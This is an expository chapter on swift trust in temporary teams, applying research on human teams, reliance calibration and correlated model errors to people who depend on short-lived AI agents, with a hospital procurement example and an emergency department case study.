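# Swift trust when people work with short-lived AI agents

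## Swift trust, calibrated reliance and short-lived agents

Swift trust is the trust that people give one another at the start of temporary work, before they have any history together. Organizational researchers have used the term since 1996, mostly for human teams that form quickly and then break up. People who work with AI agents (programs that use a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, calling other software as they go) are now often in a similar position.

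Suppose a hospital purchasing officer opens her queue at ten in the morning and finds an AI agent's comparison of three suppliers' bids, with a recommendation to take the second. Another program started the agent at 9:15, gave it the bids and a page of instructions beginning "You are a senior procurement analyst", and will shut it down once she signs off. She has never worked with this agent and never will again, and the contract has to go out by noon. She could redo the comparison herself, but then the agent would have saved her no work. Such a situation is plausible. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) describe in *Fortune* agents that trigger actions and hand work from one system to another, and argue that this changes the human role.

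### The 1996 argument

In most accounts, trust builds slowly. One person takes a small risk on another, the other behaves well, and a larger risk follows. The result is knowledge-based trust, which is formed from what one has seen a particular partner do. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) pointed out that people in temporary groups often act as if this process had already taken place. They define a temporary group as people with no shared history who come together for a limited time and a specific purpose, and who do not expect to work together again.

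Such a group would reach its deadline before it had enough evidence to judge its members. Members need one another's work from the start, and anyone who waits for colleagues to prove themselves will spend the project watching them and building safeguards. People therefore base their expectations on imported information (what they already believe from earlier experience, reputation or third parties) and category cues (signs of what kind of partner they are dealing with, such as a profession). Thompson (2014), in *Swift trust*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, gives the chapter's formal definition, in which members presume that everyone in the group is there because of a relevant history that nobody needs to check. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* treats swift trust and knowledge-based trust as products of fundamentally different processes.

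Swift trust can be reasonable, rather than wishful thinking, because something usually supports the presumption that the other party is trustworthy.

Much of this trust comes from clear roles. If a stranger joins as the structural engineer, the others know what she will do and can guess at her training. Thompson quotes Roderick Kramer, an organizational psychologist who co-wrote the chapter, as saying that people trust the "system of expertise" behind a role more than the person who fills it. Meyerson and colleagues therefore expected trust to grow faster when people deal with each other through their roles than as personalities, and to weaken when roles are unclear.

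Reputation also matters, even when team members do not expect to meet again. The chapter proposes that trust develops faster where the labor pool is small and workers are vulnerable. In a small trade, someone who lets a team down can expect the next team to hear about it.

In Thompson's summary, when a respected leader visibly picks the group's members, they also gain some of the leader's own credibility. Members who have never met can trust each other because they trust the leader's judgment in choosing them.

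The argument has limits, and its authors named several. They expected swift trust when members depend on one another moderately. Members who hardly depend on one another don't need it, and when they depend on one another completely there is "too little data for too high stakes". People under time pressure also tend to look for signs that confirm their first impression. This helps swift trust survive small disappointments, though not large ones, but a wrong first impression can also last. The shortcuts can just as easily produce distrust. Thompson reports that some Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan took their civilian counterparts' youth for a lack of competence, and that the civilians felt they had to demonstrate their expertise before anyone paid attention to their views.

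The 1996 chapter was a conceptual argument built on existing literature. Thompson complains that it never ranks its long list of conditions or explains how long a group can last and still count as temporary. Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021), in *How to create trust quickly*, tried to settle the ranking. They asked 172 project managers to recall their last completed project and rate how much they had trusted their teammates' ability, integrity and benevolence early on. Of seven possible bases for trust, only clear roles and the likelihood of working together again predicted all three ratings. The largest regression coefficient for role clarity was for trust in ability (0.50), while the largest for future work was for trust in benevolence (0.43). A good reputation predicted only trust in ability, and weakly (0.16). Certificates and professional memberships predicted none of the ratings once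 the analysis took the other factors into account.

The managers answered from memory in a single survey after the projects had ended, so those who came to like a team may have remembered its roles as clearer than they were. More important here, the survey measured what was associated with trust, not whether the teammates deserved it.

### How a short-lived agent differs from a human stranger

A short-lived agent is an AI agent that a person or program starts for one task or session and ends afterwards, and that keeps no memory of the people it worked with. The purchasing officer's agent is one, and it closely fits the 1996 description of a temporary partner with no history, one purpose, a short life and no second meeting. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming (2026)* has already applied swift trust to machines, in teams such as firefighters who each operate several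 robots in a search. It lists the components of swift trust as environmental factors, imported information, individual tendencies to trust and surface-level cues. All of these are present at the hospital too, but the amount of evidence behind them is different.

The agent has no future reputation to protect, because this instance will not have another job. The company that trained the model and the people who set the agent up do have reputations, but a botched bid comparison reaches them, if at all, as one complaint among thousands. This doesn't mean the agent will be careless, since its conduct comes from its training and instructions. But the officer has one less reason to presume good conduct than she would with a freelance analyst, and among the project managers, the prospect of working together again was one of the two best predictors of trust.

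She might respond by asking a second agent to check the first. With people this is sensible, since two analysts seldom make exactly the same mistake. Two agents may well be two copies of one model. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured what happens then, in tasks where models had to work out from teammates' behavior what those teammates wanted or meant. Going from the model GPT-5.4-mini to the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 cut the error rate from 32% to 11% on teammates about whom the models had evidence. The chance that three copies all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. Had the copies erred independently, those last two figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. Dividing one set of numbers by the other gives a more intuitive version: when one copy of the weaker model was wrong, the other two were wrong along with it about half the time, and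 for the stronger model about four times in five. Better models make fewer mistakes, but another copy catches a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. (People show the same pattern in a milder form.)

Those tasks were games and job assignments, which are quite different from contract work, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions. It finds that when two models are both wrong, they are much more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are accurate models or share a developer or base architecture. A checker from a different developer should therefore help more than another copy of the same model, though not as much as one would hope.

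Adding more copies runs into a ceiling, and *Epistemic Sybil Resistance (2026)* works out where it lies. Let several agents each extract the same quantity from the same evidence. The evidence itself carries noise with variance σ², every agent adds a reading error with variance ν², and a share γ of that reading error is common to all of them. With m agents, the variance of their average is

σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m.

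Only the last term shrinks as m grows. If the evidence has no noise and the copies share half of their reading error (γ = 0.5), no number of copies is worth more than two independent readers.

Shared errors can do harm or help, depending on how the work fits together. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two judgments, each right 80% of the time. If the job fails only when both are wrong, as when one agent checks another, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If the job fails when either is wrong, as when two agents each supply a part that the whole depends on, fully shared errors help, lowering the failure rate from 36% to 20%. The officer's second opinion is the first kind of case, where shared errors do harm.

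An agent's role is also a weaker sign of competence than a person's. A human procurement analyst has usually done some procurement, and an employer has looked at their résumé. "You are a senior procurement analyst" is a sentence in a prompt, and whoever wrote it could as easily have written "tax lawyer". Assigning a role can affect performance, but not reliably. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model it is an expert usually improves its performance or makes no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the description could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed, and cites one study in which such roles did not reliably improve answers to factual questions.

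This is in tension with the survey of project managers, in which trust was associated with clear roles but not with certificates. A prompt can give an agent a clear role with no effort. That role still helps the officer know which job the agent was meant to do, but the title is very weak evidence that the agent can do it.

It is also unclear who has vouched for the agent. The closest equivalent to the respected leader who picks the team is whoever chose the model, wrote the instructions and decided which documents the agent could open. The officer may not know who that was, and in her case a program started the agent.

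An agent's reliability is easier to measure than a human stranger's. The hospital could run the model through 500 old tenders in a morning to see how often it gets them right. It couldn't do that with a human stranger, so somebody has to vouch for him. The model's result would also carry over from one instance to the next as long as the model, instructions, tools and type of work stayed the same, whereas one analyst's result wouldn't carry over to another with the same degree. Capiola, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Is This Even Relevant?*, asked 50 online participants to imagine sharing a security job with a stranger, and showed them single facts about that person. Forty-eight considered the partner's reliability relevant. On a seven-point scale, the average likelihood of relying on the partner was 6.2 for a reliable one and 1.6 for an unreliable one.

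A single accuracy figure from such a test can still mislead. Beaumaster and Schrater point out that the accuracy one needs depends on how much is lost when the model is wrong. If a correct action gains one unit and a wrong one loses L units, acting at accuracy a gains a − (1 − a)L on average, which is positive only when a is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% when L = 1, 80% when L = 4 and 90% when L = 9, so the same model can be accurate enough for office stationery but not for ventilators. In their tests, an accuracy threshold ruled out helpful uses of trained classifiers in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and error loss, because those classifiers rarely made the kind of mistake that loses the most. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, language models that made their teams worse passed the threshold, because the models' mistakes coincided.

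### Trust and reliance

So far "trust" has covered both what the officer thinks of the agent and what she does with its work, but these are different things. The standard definition, which Capiola and colleagues quote from a 1995 paper by Mayer and others, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control them. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is the behavior of acting on the agent's output. If the officer distrusts the comparison but signs because it is 11:40, she has relied on it. According to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trust and reliance do not rise and fall together because trust guides the intention to rely, but saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk also influence what people do.

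Overreliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Reliance is calibrated when it is high where the agent is right and low where it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure this. In 20 of them, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. Comparing the two answers gives several measures of reliance.

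| Measure | What researchers count | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | How often the person agrees with the advice | 8 |
| Switch fraction | How often the person changes the first answer after seeing the advice | 8 |
| Overreliance | How often the person accepts wrong advice | 13 |
| Underreliance | How often the person rejects right advice | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | How often a person who starts out wrong moves to right advice | 10 |
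| Relative self-reliance | How often a person who starts out right resists wrong advice | 9 |

Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on the AI, but not whether they were right to. The plain over- and underreliance counts do take correctness into account, but they count people as overreliant if they give a wrong answer, see the AI give the same one, and keep it, even though the advice didn't change their answer. The last two measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so they come closer to measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad.

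Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for any of these. Participants can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them. The experiments also differ from the purchasing officer's situation. Laypeople or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies, many of them on tasks unrelated to anything they knew. The officer started with the agent's answer rather than her own, so she has nothing to compare it with unless she does the work again.

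### A worked example

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When the person working with it doesn't follow its answer, she answers alone and is right half the time.

If she follows the agent on 90% of the questions, regardless of whether it is right, she accepts 72 of its right answers and 18 of its wrong ones. She answers the other 10 questions herself and gets 5 right, for a total of 77. If somebody then warns her that AI makes mistakes, she might follow it on only 70% of the questions, again regardless of whether it is right. She would accept 56 right answers and get 15 of the remaining 30 right on her own, so her added caution would lower her total to 71.

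In the third case, she follows the agent on 90% of the questions where it is right but only 40% of those where it is wrong. She accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and answers the other 20 questions herself, getting 10 right. Her total is 82, compared with 80 for the agent alone.

One formula covers all of these. If she follows a fraction r of the right answers and a fraction w of the wrong ones, her expected score is

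50 + 40r − 10w.

Right answers count four times as much as wrong ones because there are four times as many of them. If a warning makes her reject an extra 10% of the agent's right answers, she loses four points, and to break even she must also reject an extra 40% of the wrong ones. General wariness instead lowers r and w together, so she loses three correct answers for every ten-point drop in reliance.

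The result of this example depends on the numbers chosen. If the agent were right on only 40 questions, the same all-round wariness would help, because she would do better alone. The example also assumes that every mistake is equally bad and that she does as well on the questions the agent gets wrong as on the rest. In practice, the questions the agent gets wrong may be hard for her too, in which case she would gain less by rejecting its answers.

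Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the same distinction into a general method. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They then compare the person's score with the scores of two ideal decision-makers. The first makes the best use of all the available information. The second does the same, but must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The gap between the two ideal scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The gap between the second ideal score and the person's score is the loss from following the AI on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss.

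A simplified version fits the example if the ideal decision-maker can always tell when the agent is right. She would follow the agent only on its 80 right answers and get half of the rest right, for a score of 90.

| How the person follows the agent | Correct answers | Ideal score at the same overall rate | Lost to the overall rate | Lost to poor picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
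| 90% throughout | 77 | 85 | 5 | 8 |
| 70% throughout | 71 | 85 | 5 | 14 |
| 90% when right, 40% when wrong | 82 | 90 | 0 | 8 |

The person who follows the agent 90% of the time relies on it too much, since the ideal rate is 80%. But if she drops to 80% throughout, without getting better at choosing when to follow it, her score falls from 77 to 74.

A similar imbalance can appear in real data. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. As the original researchers had concluded, participants followed the AI more than they should have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always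 following it would have beaten almost everything they did. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than those who saw a heatmap explaining its predictions. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learned something from the accuracy figure about how the AI's answers relate to the truth that they did not learn from the heatmap. It is less clear how one overall number helps anyone decide about a particular review.

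An accuracy figure from past tenders would be enough for the purchasing officer to decide whether to accept the agent's comparisons by default. To do better than that default, she needs to know something more specific, such as that the agent tends to misread price tables in scanned documents. She can then spend the time before noon checking the lines that come from those tables.

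## Teams of strangers: judgments by category and by early conduct

The 1996 chapter on swift trust argued that strangers in temporary groups first judge one another by category because they haven't yet seen how the others behave. It included no measurements of what happens once they have seen this. The experiment in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust in Face-to-Face and Virtual Team Members* (Robert, Dennis and Hung, 2009) measured it by having 203 business students at a large American university judge three fictional teammates twice, first from a short description and then after reading how each had behaved on a project.

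### Tom, Peter and Jane

The experiment opened with a fake "perceptual style" test. Each student looked at eight optical illusions by M. C. Escher and reported which image they saw first. Whatever they answered, the software told them they were "grounding-oriented", supposedly meaning that they take in the whole picture before adding details. "Figural-oriented" people supposedly start with the striking details. The researchers wanted a category with no history and no bearing on the work, so that students could favor it only because they belonged to it. The researchers then asked how much the students agreed that grounding-oriented people are more trustworthy, more honest and better at tasks (their in-group bias), and how much they trusted people in general (their disposition to trust).

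The student participants then read about the teammates, Tom, Peter and Jane, who were third-year management students. They had two weeks to build a website for people applying to business school, for 5% of their semester grade. Tom was grounding-oriented, like the participant, and Peter and Jane were figural-oriented. Some participants read that the team would meet face to face, and others read that its members were at different universities and could communicate only by email.

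That was all the students knew when they first rated the three teammates. They said how risky the project seemed, how much they trusted each teammate, and how willing they would be to give that teammate complete responsibility for the project. In one item, they had to say whether, given Tom's track record, they saw no reason to doubt his competence. Tom had no track record, but the students answered anyway, roughly as the 1996 chapter predicts people in temporary groups will do.

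They then read two weeks of messages among the three. Trust researchers usually divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity (keeping to acceptable principles, which includes doing what one said one would do) and benevolence (caring about the other party's interests), and each character was strong in one of these:

- Peter had ability. He promised the web pages within a week, admitted on day 11 that he hadn't started, and then produced pages that loaded perfectly. On the night before the deadline he went out with his girlfriend.
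- Jane had integrity. She warned the others on the first day that she was busy and that the project was not her priority, but said she would do her part. She did, though the text she wrote didn't flow, and she declined to improve it.
- Tom had benevolence. He cheered the team on, forgot the one thing he had promised to send, and struggled with the database. At the end he stayed to finish everything so that nobody's grade would suffer.

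Finally, the students imagined joining these three on a similar project and rated them again. The whole session took about 45 minutes.

### What changed once behavior was known

The coefficients below are standardized. A value of 0.3 means that students who were one standard deviation higher on the predictor were about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the outcome, with the other predictors held constant.

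| Predictor | Outcome | Before behavior was known | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | Trust in the teammate | 0.317 | 0.034 (not significant) |
| In-group bias | Trust in the teammate | 0.132 | 0.025 (not significant) |
| Perceived ability | Trust in the teammate | not measured | 0.422 |
| Perceived integrity | Trust in the teammate | not measured | 0.298 |
| Perceived benevolence | Trust in the teammate | not measured | 0.138 |
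| Team works by email | Perceived risk | 0.566 | 0.251 |
| First willingness to hand over the project | Later willingness | does not apply | 0.217 |

At the start, the best predictor of trust in a teammate was how much the student trusted people in general. Everyone had read practically the same description, so these differences came from the students and not from Tom, Peter or Jane. Such trust can't be calibrated, because it doesn't vary with the person being trusted. After students had read a single transcript of messages, both early predictors predicted almost nothing, and perceived ability and integrity became the main predictors. This is the shift from category-based trust to knowledge-based trust.

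The false label had a small effect. Its correlation with trust was 0.15, so it accounts for about 2% of the differences in trust. Robert and colleagues describe this effect as strong and suggest that real categories such as race, gender or occupation could matter much more, and they may be right about real categories. The label's effect is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated each student's ratings of three teammates as separate cases, producing 609 cases from 203 students. Since the three descriptions were nearly identical, most students probably gave three similar ratings, which would make the effective sample size closer to 203. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.15 is only just statistically significant with 203 cases (p ≈ 0.03). The paper also never compares the students' initial trust in Tom with their trust in the other two teammates, which would have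 been the most direct test of whether sharing a label helped him.

The later coefficients, by contrast, are probably too large, because the trust measure asked almost the same question as the ability measure. Students who had just said they felt confident about Peter's skills were then asked whether they saw any reason to doubt his competence. Ability and integrity were also hard to separate (the correlation between them was about 0.7), so the gap between 0.422 and 0.298 is weak evidence that one mattered more than the other. These problems don't undermine the main result, which is that conduct displaced the label and the student's general disposition as predictors of trust.

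The stakes also changed between the two ratings. The second project counted for 15% of the participant's grade but only 5% of the teammates' grades. Average perceived risk rose from 2.69 to 3.75 among students who read about face-to-face teams, and from 3.43 to 4.17 among those who read about email teams. The design can't separate the effect of having watched Peter miss his deadlines from the effect of having more to lose.

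The comparison between email and meetings is better controlled, since the words in the two transcripts were identical. Students thought the project riskier when they believed the team worked by email, and this effect fell by more than half once they knew how the members behaved. People mostly work with AI agents through text, so they may start with some of the same wariness. The paper gives some reason to expect that wariness to shrink once they have seen the agent work.

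### Does the first judgment last?

The first judgment persisted to some extent, since students who were more willing at the start to hand a teammate the project were still more willing after reading the transcript (the 0.217 in the table). Robert and colleagues conclude that this judgment influenced how students interpreted the later behavior, even though the factors behind it no longer mattered.

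Another possible explanation is that some people choose higher numbers on questionnaires, and the same people answered the same questions twice within an hour. To rule this out, a researcher has to assign the first impressions at random.

Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 employees in Switzerland a staged job interview in which a candidate faced an accusation about her competence in an earlier job. She apologized in one version and denied the accusation in the other. All the participants then learned something good about her. Those who had seen the apology still trusted her more at the end, so the first impression lasted. But the good news raised trust by about the same amount in both groups, so the researchers didn't find the bias they were looking for, in which people give more weight to news that fits what they already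 think.

If first impressions distort how people interpret later evidence, showing them more evidence may not correct a bad start, but if first impressions only add a fixed amount to the final judgment, enough evidence will outweigh them. The Swiss result favors the second view, although the study tested only good news. Bad news after a good first impression may work differently.

A person's first judgment of a short-lived agent may be the only one that counts. Tom, Peter and Jane came back for a second project, but the purchasing officer's agent won't. If her next agent has the same setup, what she learned about this one becomes part of what she knows about the category. Trust based on category is then harder to separate from trust based on early conduct than it is with people.

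The students never worked with anyone, and no real grade depended on their answers. In defense of written scenarios, Robert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which studies with and without them found almost the same correlation (0.34 and 0.33). That correlation was between explanations and people's reactions to decisions, so it is weak evidence about trust in teammates. Business students with an average age of 22 are also a narrow group, though they are familiar with class projects. The written format may suit research on trust in AI agents better than research on human teams, because an officer who reads an agent's output also meets her partner only as text, although she, unlike the students, faces real consequences.

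### Eight weeks of email

*Is Anybody Out There?* (Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner, 1998) followed 75 teams for eight weeks, each with four to six members living in different countries. The project included two weeks of trust-building exercises, which affected how members saw one another's ability, integrity and benevolence.

Early on, perceived integrity was the strongest predictor of trust in the team and perceived benevolence was the weakest. The effect of perceived ability declined over the weeks. The low ranking of benevolence matches the students' judgments of Tom. It also makes sense for short work, because over eight weeks it matters less whether a colleague cares about you than whether they send what they promised.

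The two studies differ on how much disposition matters. Among the 75 teams, a member's general tendency to trust people had a significant effect that stayed the same throughout. In the later experiment, the effect almost disappeared after students read one transcript. The most likely reason is that the students had clearer evidence. The researchers wrote the transcript to make each character's strengths and weaknesses obvious, and every student read all of it. A member of a real distributed team sees a few messages, some of them late, and has to guess why a colleague has gone quiet. The observer's own disposition has more influence when the evidence is less conclusive. If so, conduct replaces category and the observer's temperament as the basis for trust only when people can see that conduct clearly, and spending time together isn't enough.

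The purchasing officer sees a finished comparison and perhaps a summary of how the agent made it, but not which page the agent misread. Two officers looking at the same document could reach quite different levels of trust because one is a more trusting person, and neither would find anything in the document to correct her judgment.

Jarvenpaa and colleagues also read the email of six teams, the three with the highest trust and the three with the lowest. The high-trust teams used a set of strategies that the low-trust teams rarely or never used, and the researchers took these as signs of swift trust. Robert and colleagues drew on this study and its 1999 successor to advise managers. They recommended frequent, regular messages in which members share the work they have produced, and warned that people who don't get a prompt reply may assume the worst about whoever is silent.

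This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is thin. Six teams chosen from the two extremes can show which habits go together with trust, but not whether the habits or the trust came first. People who trust their teammates probably write to them more often and share unfinished work more readily, so some of the good habits may have resulted from trust.

In *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* (1999), Jarvenpaa and Leidner reported descriptive case studies of teams whose members were separated by location and culture, shared a project, and could afford to communicate only by computer. They concluded that such teams may experience a form of swift trust, but that it appears "very fragile and temporal", where "temporal" means that it may not last.

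Swift trust is likely to be fragile because members base it on what they expect, and they have no good experiences to set against a bad one. When all contact is by message, an unanswered email is also a large part of what anyone knows about the person who didn't answer. In the experiment with Tom, Peter and Jane, the label's effect disappeared rapidly, which Robert and colleagues read as a further sign that swift trust is fragile.

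This seems to contradict the other finding, that first judgments last, but both can be true. The carry-over coefficient shows that students who started out more trusting than others tended to end up more trusting than others, whether or not average trust changed. Trust in Peter could have collapsed across the whole sample while the students who began with the most trust still trusted him more than the others did. The paper doesn't report average trust before and after, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

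A follow-up by Jarvenpaa, Shaw and Staples, *Toward Contextualized Theories of Trust* (2004), also found that the role of trust changes as a team gets older. Early on, members who thought well of their teammates trusted the team more and saw it as more cohesive. Later, the relationship between team communication and members' perceptions of the results depended on how much they trusted the team. A short-lived agent belongs almost entirely to the early phase, when good expectations lead directly to trust.

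The advice about prompt and frequent messages doesn't apply well to agents. In a human team, a quick and substantial reply takes effort, so it helps to distinguish a committed colleague from one who is doing the minimum. An agent replies within seconds and can send progress reports all morning without effort, whether or not it has understood the bids, so the officer can infer from its speed only that the software is running.

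Integrity applies better to agents, at least the part about whether words match deeds. If an agent says it read all three bids in full, a teammate can check that claim in a minute against a log of the files it opened. With a human stranger, teammates usually can't make this kind of check until the first missed deadline.

### When swift trust is accurate

The studies so far have examined how much people trust, or what their trust depends on. In *Worthy of swift trust?* (2018), Schilke and Huang examined whether people trust the right partners. They count a trust decision as accurate when a person neither trusts someone who will let them down nor refuses to trust someone when doing so would have benefited them. The first error corresponds to overreliance and the second to underreliance.

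Their paper contains three studies. In the first two, which were experiments, a short contact with a partner before the decision made people's trust more accurate. The contact also led people to consider how the situation looked to their partner, which psychologists call other-focused perspective taking. Those who did so judged the partner better, and perspective taking accounted for the gain in accuracy, at least statistically. In the third study, the contact helped because of the partner's words, not the partner's appearance.

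People can learn little about a stranger from the stranger's category, and a full record takes weeks to build up, but a short conversation can already improve their judgment. The useful cues were verbal, which suggests that communicating by text needn't be a handicap.

But another experiment shows that words can mislead. For *Investigating the Role of Self-Awareness on Trust-Relevant Criteria*, Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2024) recruited 128 people online to play a puzzle game with a partner they had never met. Each player could put pieces into a private puzzle, which earned that player four cents a piece, or into a joint one, which earned both players three cents a piece. Players also lost three cents for every joint piece their partner left out. The partner was in fact a script, which always performed equally well in a practice round and then sent one chat message. Half the participants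 read a modest message in which the partner admitted that nobody is perfect and promised to do its best. The others read a boastful one in which it claimed to have the whole thing figured out.

Before the real game began, participants rated the modest partner higher for integrity and benevolence. The average benevolence ratings were 3.94 for the modest partner and 3.60 for the other, on a five-point scale. Ratings of ability hardly differed (4.00 and 3.98). The partner's message did not predict its later conduct, because the researchers had assigned the two separately. In the next two rounds, the partner placed all ten of its joint pieces for some participants and only three for others. This conduct changed participants' judgments by about the same amount whichever message they had read.

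The participants believed they were playing with a person, but they were in effect dealing with software whose modest remarks someone else had written. The officer is in the same position when an agent opens with a graceful remark about its limitations. Conduct had a strong effect in this game, but the participants saw a score after every round, while the officer gets none before noon.

### Brief contact with an agent

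None of these experiments used a partner that people knew to be an AI system, so it is still unknown whether brief contact would make trust in an agent more accurate. Ordinary conversation will probably help less with an agent than with a person, because a cue is useful only if sound partners show it more often than unsound ones. A human analyst who hasn't understood the bids will often give a muddled account of them, but a language model can write a clear account of a comparison that it got wrong.

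Suppose, for illustration, that four in five comparisons are sound, whether a human analyst or an agent made them. Suppose also that human analysts explain themselves clearly 80% of the time when their work is sound and 30% of the time when it isn't. A clear explanation then multiplies the odds that the work is sound, initially 4 to 1, by 0.80/0.30, which raises the probability from 80% to about 91%. If an agent explains itself clearly 98% of the time when it is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong, a clear explanation raises the probability only from 80% to about 80.5%. The officer therefore learns almost nothing from the agent's clear explanation about whether its work is sound, and she will be overconfident if she responds to it as she would to a person's.

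She would do better to ask a question that the agent would probably get wrong if its comparison were unsound. She could ask for the page on which the second supplier states its penalty for late delivery, and then open that page. If the agent passes this test 95% of the time when its comparison is sound and 40% of the time when it is unsound, a pass raises the probability that the comparison is sound to about 90%, nearly as much as the human analyst's clear explanation did. A failure lowers it to 25%. The answer is useful because she can check it against the document, however the agent phrases it.

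Perspective taking may need a similar adjustment. Schilke and Huang studied social dilemmas, in which each side can gain by exploiting the other, so it helps to work out what the partner wants. The officer has more reason to worry that the agent misread a table than that it is trying to take her money. For her, taking the agent's point of view would mean asking about its situation rather than its character: which files it could open, whether the scanned pages were legible, and whether anyone had told it that the hospital already has a contract with one of the bidders. She can answer some of these questions without asking the agent.

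## Emergency department pods: how roles let strangers work together

Doctors and nurses in a large emergency department often work with colleagues they have never met, because the department never closes and shifts are staggered. They seldom have time to assess one another, so they rely on roles, much as the 1996 chapter predicts. In *Team Scaffolds*, Valentine and Edmondson (2015) studied a hospital where everyone had a clear role, but the work still went badly until managers changed how they grouped the roles.

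### Charts on a counter

The department at "City Hospital" (a pseudonym) had two large rooms, with separate workstations for doctors and nurses. When a patient arrived, staff put the chart on a counter. Any free nurse could take it, do their part and put it back. Any free resident (a junior doctor) then picked it up, ordered tests and returned it for any free attending (a senior doctor), who approved or changed the resident's decisions. The system was meant to ensure that nobody sat idle while a patient waited. But the department was so slow that a national benchmarking group considered it an outlier, and about 10% of patients left before anyone had seen them.

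The counter worked for passing work from one person to the next, but emergency care involves a lot of back and forth. A resident who has ordered a blood test needs to know if the nurse couldn't find a vein. The nurse needs to know when another patient is waiting only for a blood pressure reading before going home. Under the old system, a doctor might share six patients with six different nurses. Staff recalled not knowing their partners' names or faces, or where to find them. One nurse described crossing the department and timidly interrupting a doctor. Another remembered a "giant stack of orders" that nobody monitored, so a lab test could take half an hour or two and a half hours without anyone remarking on it.

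Staff described the period before the redesign from memory. Valentine and Edmondson did most of their interviews six and twelve months after it, and they warn that hindsight may have affected these accounts. The evidence about the old layout is firmer because the researchers toured the department two months before the redesign.

### What changed in the pods

The redesign split the department into four pods. Each was an area behind a counter with its own beds, computers and supplies. Three nurses, two residents and one attending physician typically staffed a pod. Arriving patients went to the pods in turn, and each pod's staff were jointly responsible for its patients until they left the department.

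People in the pods had no chance to get to know each other. Managers assigned staff to pods more or less at random for each shift, and within five hours everyone in a pod could have changed. The researchers sometimes saw colleagues introduce themselves after an hour of working together. The set of positions and the shared list of patients stayed the same. Valentine and Edmondson call this a "team scaffold", a structure that helps a changing group act like a team.

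Colleagues began to update each other out loud. A doctor would give an order, the nurse would repeat it, and the doctor would confirm it. Colleagues also planned around the pod's patients rather than their own lists. A nurse would take a two-minute blood pressure reading that freed a bed before starting a fifteen-minute job. Residents took over nursing tasks when the nurses were swamped, and a nurse who couldn't get a needle in would swap jobs with another nurse.

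People also held each other to account, not always pleasantly. "You cannot hide from the pod," one attending told the researchers. Another attending kept asking for a patient's tests, and the nurse kept promising to get to them. Two hours later nothing had happened, but the attending at least knew whom to ask.

Two other features of the pods make it harder to say what caused these changes. Everyone in a pod sat close together, and everyone could see how many patients each pod still had. Staff joked about the "Pod Wars", and several credited the competition for the faster pace. But nurses said they now helped other pods less, even when another pod had several very sick patients. Attendings also lost touch with one another.

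### The 40% improvement

To measure the effect, Valentine and Edmondson used the arrival and discharge times in every patient's electronic records over about 18 months, six before the redesign and twelve after. For each day a nurse or doctor worked, they calculated the average stay of the patients that person treated. They compared each person's averages before and after the redesign, adjusting for existing trends, the day of the week and the training period.

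| Daily average | Before the pods | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 251 | 321 |
| Nurses and doctors on duty | 75 | 81 |
| Time from arrival to discharge | 8.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Colleagues each person worked with | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Patients shared with each colleague | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The "40%" is a rounded figure for a drop of about three hours from about eight, or 36% using the averages in the table. The department was treating 28% more patients with 8% more staff, so a lighter workload can't explain the drop. Care does not seem to have worsened, as deaths in the department went from 0.11% to 0.09% of patients, a difference well within chance.

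Valentine and Edmondson attribute 38% of the improvement to people having fewer partners. Their regression coefficients suggest a share closer to a third, because the estimated effect of the pods shrinks from 3.7 hours to 2.5 once the analysis includes the numbers of partners and shared patients. By either estimate, most of the improvement came from something else.

Some of the improvement may not have come from the pods. The redesign team also standardized nursing assessments, lab tests and discharge paperwork, added computer alerts for overdue orders and long stays, and put all staff through a training pod. Valentine and Edmondson write that little else changed at the time, which is fair for staffing and space, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the pods from that of the other changes. There was also no comparison hospital, and a department that starts as an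 outlier has more room to improve and often improves somewhat anyway. According to a member of the redesign team, a trial pod ran alongside the old system during the pilot and got patients through in three hours. That makes an outside trend a less likely explanation, though a new pilot with managers watching it is not typical.

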